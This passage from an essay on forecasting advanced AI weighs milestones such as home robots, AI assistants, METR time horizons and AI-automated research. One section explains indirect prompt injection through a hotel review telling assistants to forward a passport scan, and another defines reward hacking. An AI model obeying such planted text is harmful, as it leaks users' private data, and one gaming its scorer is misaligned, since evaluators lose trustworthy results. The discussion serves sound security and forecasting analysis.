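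Brooks also predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Learning from examples worked for speech recognition, he argues, partly because telephone engineers had already found out which parts of a sound people need to understand it. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch. Companies record motions, which Brooks calls a beginner's mistake in his slides for a conference talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025). He argues that a robot has to decide what forces to apply, and the motions follow from those.

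The slides also give a rule of thumb that a robot technology needs at least ten years after its first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine of reliability. If Helix 2.5 counts as the demonstration, home robots would reach 99.9% no earlier than 2036. A robot that did three chores a day would fail about once a year at 99.9% reliability, compared with more than once a day at 56%.

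The best argument against Brooks is that much of the Helix 2.5 result came from data that companies can keep collecting. Both versions of the system had the same training on the three chores, so the jump from 9% to 56% came from the videos of people. According to Figure, Helix 2.5 also matched its predecessor's success rate on one task with half as much task-specific data, even though the older system had trained in the test location. In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Their errors in predicting the right movement fell so regularly that results from the models trained on less data could be used to predict the error of the one trained on the most almost exactly. If this trend continues, robots could improve much faster than a rule based on earlier generations would suggest.

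Figure published its test the month after Brooks complained about film sets. The test addresses part of that complaint, since the robot worked around furniture already in people's houses. It doesn't show that the robot can manage just about any home, because the scoring did not cover stairs or moving safely among children and pets. If the test were accepted as the laboratory demonstration Brooks predicted, it would have arrived in the earliest year he allowed.

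This result hardly tests Brooks's argument about touch. Toys, towels and duvets tolerate imprecise handling, and Holson had already explained why towels suit a robot that learns by imitation. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, published by Physical Intelligence in December 2025, provides better evidence. It reports that the company's robots did several of Holson's challenges, including washing a greasy pan, after extra training for each one. Brooks's argument would be seriously weakened if a robot trained mainly on video could button shirts and wash pans in 30 homes it had never seen. Falling errors on towels don't show that robots are getting closer to this, because the videos may not contain the missing information about force at all.

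### An assistant with a bank card

The same LessWrong author proposed that AI should replace people as personal assistants. The AI would deal with both its user and the outside world, including screening the user's messages and acting on them. Most chatbots only give advice, and the user decides what to do. An assistant that books, buys and writes for its user needs three abilities that giving advice often doesn't require.

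An assistant that acts for its user needs memory for the same reasons that companions do, but with more at stake. An assistant booking a family's summer holiday should know that the daughter is allergic to nuts, that the family is still waiting for a refund from one airline, and that the user promised a neighbour to be home by the 20th. If it forgets that promise, it could book an otherwise suitable holiday for the wrong week.

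An assistant also has to be reliable over many steps and over many repetitions of the same job. *τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reliability over repetitions by having AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks overall. When it attempted each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time in fewer than a quarter of them. Later models do far better, but repeated attempts are still a good way to test an assistant, since most people would stop using one that ordered the right groceries one month and the wrong ones the next. Etzioni complains of the same weakness when he says that agents do well on one request and badly on a nearly identical one.

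The third ability is resistance to hostile instructions. Suppose the assistant is comparing hotels, and someone has hidden a sentence in a hotel's reviews that tells AI assistants to forward the guest's passport scan to a certain address. This attack, called *indirect prompt injection*, can work because a language model receives both its user's request and the review as text, and nothing in the text reliably shows which parts it should obey. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way of sending information out, but a good personal assistant needs all three.

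Developers have reduced the problem but not solved it. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. By November it had cut the rate to about 1% for a newer model, on a different test, but still called this a meaningful risk. That seems right, because an attacker can place the same malicious text where many assistants will read it. If 100,000 assistants read it, a 1% success rate would mean 1,000 successful attacks.

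A company can also make the assistant ask for confirmation before it pays or sends anything. This prevents many expensive mistakes, but it also means the assistant is not fully trusted, and a user who must check every booking saves less time. The number of actions that users let an assistant take without confirmation would therefore be a better measure of trust than the number of users.

### Benchmark scores and actual use

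OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether AI can operate a computer. The model works from the screen of a real desktop with ordinary programs, using the mouse and keyboard to carry out a task such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. A script checks whether the computer is in the right state afterward. The best model at first completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for people. By early 2026 the leading models had roughly matched that human score on a corrected version of the test.

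OSWorld 2.0 is a harder successor to OSWorld. In June 2026, AI fully completed 20.6% of its tasks. That figure is probably out of date, because developers have released stronger models since then. Later scores that give credit for partly finished tasks can't be compared with it, because a model that did nine tenths of every task would score 90% with partial credit and zero without it.

Partial credit helps track progress because it can show improvement before a model can finish any task. But a user who asked for flights and a hotel and got only the flights may be worse off than before, so the full-completion rate is closer to what a customer would experience. Neither figure measures how the model would behave on a web page designed to deceive it.

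People use assistants that can act for them, but the evidence doesn't show how much users trust these assistants. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Jeremy Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can operate websites. Work tasks and learning made up 57% of the requests for it to act. The two largest narrower topics, courses and shopping for goods, together made up 22%. However, a shopping request may only involve comparing prices, and people who try a new AI browser in its first months are unusually keen on AI. Several of the researchers worked for Perplexity.

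With ordinary chatbots, the user still does the last step. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that about 40% of messages asked for some output, such as a draft or a piece of code. If the output is an email, the user normally reads it and decides whether to send it.

Websites can also block assistants. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity to stop Comet's assistant from shopping on Amazon for users. If shops keep assistants out, few people will buy things this way, even if AI is capable of doing it.

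### Whether advanced AI could arrive first

Advanced AI, as defined here, could arrive without a home robot, since accounting and writing software don't require hands. It might then help engineers design better robot hands and training methods, but they would still have to build factories and test the robots around people. A good home robot could also arrive first if training on enough video of people doing chores can substitute for general intelligence.

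The connection between home robots and other AI may even have weakened. Helix 02 started from a general model that had already learned from images and text, so it benefited from progress elsewhere in AI, but Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index. A better chatbot would not automatically lead to a better Helix, although the two fields still share methods and chips, and both improve with more data.

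An unreliable assistant is harder to reconcile with advanced AI. Office workers book trips, answer strangers' emails and pay invoices, and AI that can't do these things without supervision falls short of doing nearly all the work that people do at a computer. The assistant's failures therefore show that advanced AI is not here yet, but not that it is far away. The best score on the original OSWorld benchmark rose from 12% to the human level in about two years, so using the failures to set a minimum wait would repeat the mistake in Brooks's argument about driving.

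The example below uses invented probabilities to show how much the two milestones differ as evidence. The home robot must do all three LessWrong chores in 90% of unfamiliar houses. The assistant must handle a thousand users' bookings, purchases and correspondence for three months, making serious mistakes no more often than a human assistant would. Each milestone has a five-year deadline, and the starting probability of advanced AI within ten years is 30%.

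| | Home robot | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if advanced AI arrives within ten years | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability if it does not | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Forecast if reached | 46% | 58% |
| Forecast if missed | 24% | 10% |

A lack of home robots is weak evidence that advanced AI is further off, because in many scenarios advanced AI arrives without them. A lack of assistants that act for their users would be strong evidence if the cause was that AI couldn't do the job, but much weaker evidence if shops had blocked assistants or developers had kept their best models for themselves.

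An AI might do excellent office work and still be easy to trick with hostile instructions. A company could use it on internal documents, where few strangers can plant instructions, long before a consumer could safely let it browse the web with a bank card. What unsafe assistants indicate about advanced AI therefore depends on whether they fail at ordinary bookings or only when somebody attacks them. Failure at ordinary bookings counts against advanced AI being near, but assistants could remain vulnerable to attack even after AI has learned to do most computer work.

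## How to compare and combine milestones

Researchers can test AI on professional work without waiting for a product. A forecaster therefore has to ask what a consumer milestone adds to those tests, and how to combine pieces of evidence that may all come from the same new model.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known direct measure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Staff also check the runs for *reward hacking*, in which the agent tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.,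 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's office work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The horizon is also based on how long the tasks take people new to the project, who are slower than experienced employees. Horizons in other fields may differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to computer use and self-driving, but with less robust data.

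The measure is now less reliable for the strongest models. In January 2026, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's February 2026 progress report already called the new set "nearly saturated". When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so a handful of tasks can decide the result. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. Choices in the analysis also matter more for these models. A March 2026 METR post describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

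Outside analysts have found that the trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those figures could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error that large could make a milestone such as "a 40-hour horizon" seem to arrive about five months early or late.

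Equal multiples of a time horizon are not equally difficult to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

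METR published a new version in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), summarises the problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress is still exponential on some tasks, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

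### Capability indices

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Once models score near the maximum on one benchmark, the index can rely on harder ones.

The index, like the benchmark scores it combines, has no natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) therefore treats such measures as reliable for ranking models, but not for showing whether progress has sped up.

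Companies also build their own indexes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the difference in rates does not show that OpenAI is ahead of the trend.

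Indices and time horizons also provide much of the same information. Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of the 80% time horizon has accompanied a rise of about five index points. If the index rises 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the trend METR found. Someone who already knows a model's index score will learn little from its time horizon unless the two disagree.

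### The share of AI research done by AI

The third direct measure is the share of AI development work that AI does itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

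These are the company's own estimates, and some of the other figures measure enthusiasm more than results. For example, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, but an expensive agent may still produce work that somebody has to redo.

Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs. By his calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's reference times explain only part of the gap. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed.

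The level of reliability also matters. OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, far longer than Naam's 16 minutes for 80% success. An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a researcher who checks its output, but a customer who lets an assistant pay bills needs a success rate well above 80%. METR does not report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks. Consumer products can therefore show whether AI works almost every time for people who don't check it, which the direct measures miss.

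Independent assessments are only a partial check on self-reported figures. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes, with great uncertainty, about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Naam notes that some economists think higher spending explains much of the acceleration, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not.

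Readers can't check most of the argument in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The remaining evidence included staff polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but METR treated such answers as very weak evidence.

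METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The threshold was set in advance, but there was still a dispute about whether the models had reached it.

### What AI researchers would watch for

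None of these measures requires a consumer product, and AI researchers seem to think about milestones in much the same way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers found them through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

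Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones, or evidence that would change the researcher's mind. Eight mentioned coding ability, which included longer time horizons, and five mentioned a first demonstration of something new, such as AI training a model by itself. Some of the suggestions were quite specific:

- AI writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake.
- AI reaches a time horizon of 40 hours.
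- AI proposes a new way to refine models after their initial training, and shows that it works on a large model.
- AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive.
- AI gets better at judging whether a research idea is good, including in fields it was not trained on.
- People can no longer understand how a model works.

The paper's list includes no consumer products. This is weaker evidence against consumer milestones than it seems, because the interviewers asked about signs that AI was speeding up AI research. A researcher could think robotaxis are informative about other kinds of AI and still have no reason to mention them. The sample is also small, and people who agree to such interviews have probably thought more about self-improving AI than those who decline.

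The interviews give one reason to expect products to be late. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Two suggested that such a decision would be a milestone. If they are right, a long gap between what companies have and what they sell could be a warning, even though customers would notice only a lack of new products.

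Two of the suggested milestones, a 40-hour horizon and the ability to judge ideas, already show how hard milestones are to use. The researcher who suggested the 40-hour horizon thought it might take five more doublings, or about 20 months. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models could already handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours in late 2026. But Todd derived this estimate from an index, and the old METR tasks could not have confirmed it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a test included in METR's November update. A forecaster could therefore conclude that AI was ahead of schedule or behind it, depending on whether they watched only the horizon or only judgement.

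### Double counting

If AI reaches two milestones that each have a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying the odds by 3 twice raises a 30% forecast to about 79%. This is correct only if the milestones are *conditionally independent*, meaning that if you already knew whether advanced AI was near, learning that AI had reached one milestone would not change your estimate of whether it had reached the other.

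Milestones that come from the same model break this condition. Suppose the first milestone is an assistant that runs people's errands and the second is a companion that gives consistent advice for six months. Each has a probability of 0.6 if advanced AI is near and 0.2 if it is not. But one new language model with a much better memory could make both possible. Once the assistant succeeds, the companion is likely to succeed either way, and its probability might rise to 0.9 if advanced AI is near and 0.75 if it is not. The second success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.75, or 1.2.

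| | If independent | If one model drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of both, if advanced AI is near | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Probability of both, if it is not | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 9 | 3.6 |
| Forecast after both successes (from 30%) | 79% | 61% |

The first success alone raises the forecast to 56%, so the second adds only five points.

A failure after the first success would change the forecast more. The probability that the companion fails is then 0.1 if advanced AI is near and 0.25 if it is not. The ratio is 0.4, so a failure lowers the forecast from 56% to 34%. Disagreement between two milestones that share a cause can therefore be quite informative, even though agreement between them is only weak confirmation.

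The correct rule is to multiply the first ratio by the ratio for the second milestone *given the first*. McCaslin and colleagues used a similar approach in their conditional trees, where an interviewee could give the probability of an event assuming an earlier one had happened. In practice, grouping milestones by what drives them helps. Assistants, companions, AI novels, time horizons and automated research all depend mainly on language models. Home robots depend more on recordings of people using their hands, and robotaxis on driving data and permits, although both increasingly share methods with the first group.

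Double counting can also happen when two estimates rely on the same measurement. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled rests partly on Anthropic's own capability index, and Todd used the same index to estimate the 30-to-40-hour horizon. If the index exaggerates recent progress, both figures are too high. Similarly, ten newspaper articles about the METR assessment count as one piece of evidence.

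### Nine milestones compared

The next table scores seven consumer milestones and two direct measures from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) and gives the reason for each score. All have a five-year deadline, and the target is advanced AI within ten years. The scores are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably change most of them by a point.

| Milestone | What determines its likelihood ratio | Lead time | Difficulty of gaming | Quality of data |
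|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes 80% of week-long research tasks at a leading developer, and outsiders confirm it | Research is computer work, and AI that does it can speed up the rest | 2: advanced AI could follow soon after | 3: the developer influences which tasks count | 2: mostly private company records |
| METR measures an 80% time horizon of a working month, open-ended tasks included | Most office jobs need long unsupervised work, but the tasks are mainly technical | 4: no product has to exist | 4: METR checks for reward hacking | 3: published method, few long tasks |
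| An assistant runs a thousand users' affairs for three months with no more serious mistakes than a human assistant | Close to ordinary office work | 2: safety tests and shops can delay it | 2: hidden staff could correct mistakes | 2: companies rarely publish error rates |
| A companion passes the six-month test of memory and judgement | Needs memory, but does not have to finish any work | 3: slow test, but monthly error rates | 4: reviewers sample ordinary replies | 1: nobody runs the test |
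| Editors recommend AI novels as often as human ones | Needs long plans, but not accurate facts | 4: needs no permits or customers | 4: one draft each, and blind judges | 1: nobody runs the test |
| A home robot does the laundry, cleans and cooks in 90% of unfamiliar houses | Needs hands, which computer work does not | 1: may well come after advanced AI | 3: new houses prevent rehearsal, but operators could help | 2: companies' own tests |
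| Robotaxis average 10,000 miles between requests for help on unmapped streets | Driving gains from general models, but not much the other way | 2: new models take time to reach cars | 3: a company can redefine "help" | 3: California counts requests, but not by type of street |
| Robotaxis give a million rides a day | Depends largely on money and permits | 1: fleets grow long after the cars work | 3: subsidies can buy rides | 4: good official counts in California, patchy elsewhere |
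| Viewers cannot detect one-minute AI videos with sound | Likely whether or not advanced AI is near | 4: generators reach the public quickly | 2: testers can pick the best clips | 3: many studies, but different clips |

Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake, because excellent records can't compensate for a milestone that comes after the event it was meant to predict. A score of 1 is better treated as a reason to reject or repair the milestone. The companion and novel milestones can be repaired if somebody is willing to run the tests, but no such repair would make a million robotaxi rides an early warning.

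### What changes with another target

Likelihood ratios depend on the outcome being forecast, so the milestones rank differently for someone forecasting AI that can do nearly all *physical* work. The next table compares the two targets, assuming a 30% chance of advanced AI within ten years and a 20% chance of AI that does physical work. Each pair of probabilities shows the chance of the milestone if the target is near, then if it is not. These probabilities are invented, but they give each milestone the same overall probability in both halves of the table, because its chance of happening can't depend on what the forecaster wants to predict.

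| Milestone | Computer work | Ratio | Rank | Physical work | Ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 0.85, 0.15 | 5.7 | 1 | 0.80, 0.25 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Month-long time horizon | 0.95, 0.25 | 3.8 | 2 | 0.85, 0.36 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Assistant | 0.80, 0.25 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.70, 0.34 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Companion's six-month test | 0.75, 0.30 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.65, 0.38 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Novels | 0.70, 0.30 | 2.3 | 5 | 0.60, 0.38 | 1.6 | 7 |
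| Home robot | 0.40, 0.20 | 2.0 | 6 | 0.70, 0.15 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Robotaxis on unmapped streets | 0.65, 0.35 | 1.9 | 7 | 0.85, 0.34 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A million robotaxi rides a day | 0.80, 0.70 | 1.1 | 8 | 0.85, 0.70 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Undetectable video | 0.95, 0.90 | 1.1 | 9 | 0.95, 0.91 | 1.0 | 9 |

The home robot moves from sixth place to first, and robotaxis on unmapped streets move from seventh to third. Their lead times also get longer, because the target now requires robots that can handle a house or a street and so would be reached later. Automated research stays near the top because AI that improves AI could also help with robots. Ride totals and convincing video, the two milestones that get the most publicity, stay at the bottom whatever the target.

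The ratio also depends on the deadline. Robotaxis on unmapped streets had a ratio of 3.3 in the earlier example, with a three-year deadline, but the ratio is 1.9 here, with a five-year deadline. The two extra years would let companies reach the milestone by slow, steady work in many futures without advanced AI.

### Keeping a list

Anyone who follows several milestones should write the probabilities down before the results arrive. An entry for the assistant might look like this:

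- **Event:** the assistant in the table above succeeds by 31 December 2031, according to an independent audit.
- **Target:** advanced AI by the end of 2036, with a starting forecast of 30%.
- **Probabilities:** 0.8 if advanced AI arrives by then, 0.25 if it does not.
- **Shared causes:** if the companion has already passed its test, use a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a success.
- **Void if:** courts or regulators forbid assistants to buy things for users.

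The date of the entry matters because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected the result. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* said that the finding had changed many people's forecasts but barely changed his own, because he had already allowed for it. He may well have, but a surprise is easier to identify and measure when the forecast is a number. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by his account, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate of about two.

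The next step is to set review dates, perhaps twice a year, and give each milestone a probability of being met by each of those dates as well as by the deadline. Otherwise a miss can't change the forecast until 2031. For example, the assistant might have a 0.3 chance of succeeding by mid-2029 if advanced AI is near, and 0.1 if it is not. If it hasn't succeeded by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and the forecast falls from 30% to 25%.

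This discipline matters more for misses than for hits. The launch of a home robot makes the news, but the continued failure of home robots to cook dinner in most homes does not. Someone who updates only when something happens will keep raising their forecast and never lower it, even if all their likelihood ratios are right.

Readers can also use the complete record to test the forecaster. The probabilities in the table imply that AI should reach between four and five of the nine milestones by the deadline. Reaching eight, or just one, would be only weak evidence against these probabilities, because a single breakthrough in language models could bring five of the milestones at once.

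When AI reaches a milestone, forecasters should multiply its ratio into the forecast once and then retire the milestone. AI has already passed the standard Turing test, so another model passing it adds almost nothing to the forecast. A harder replacement would need new probabilities, written before anyone runs the test.

A measure that has hit its ceiling needs replacing, and the old and new versions should be tested on some of the same models. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it measured 14 earlier models again, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. Without those repeat measurements, readers couldn't tell whether a jump in the next result came from a better model or a different set of tasks.
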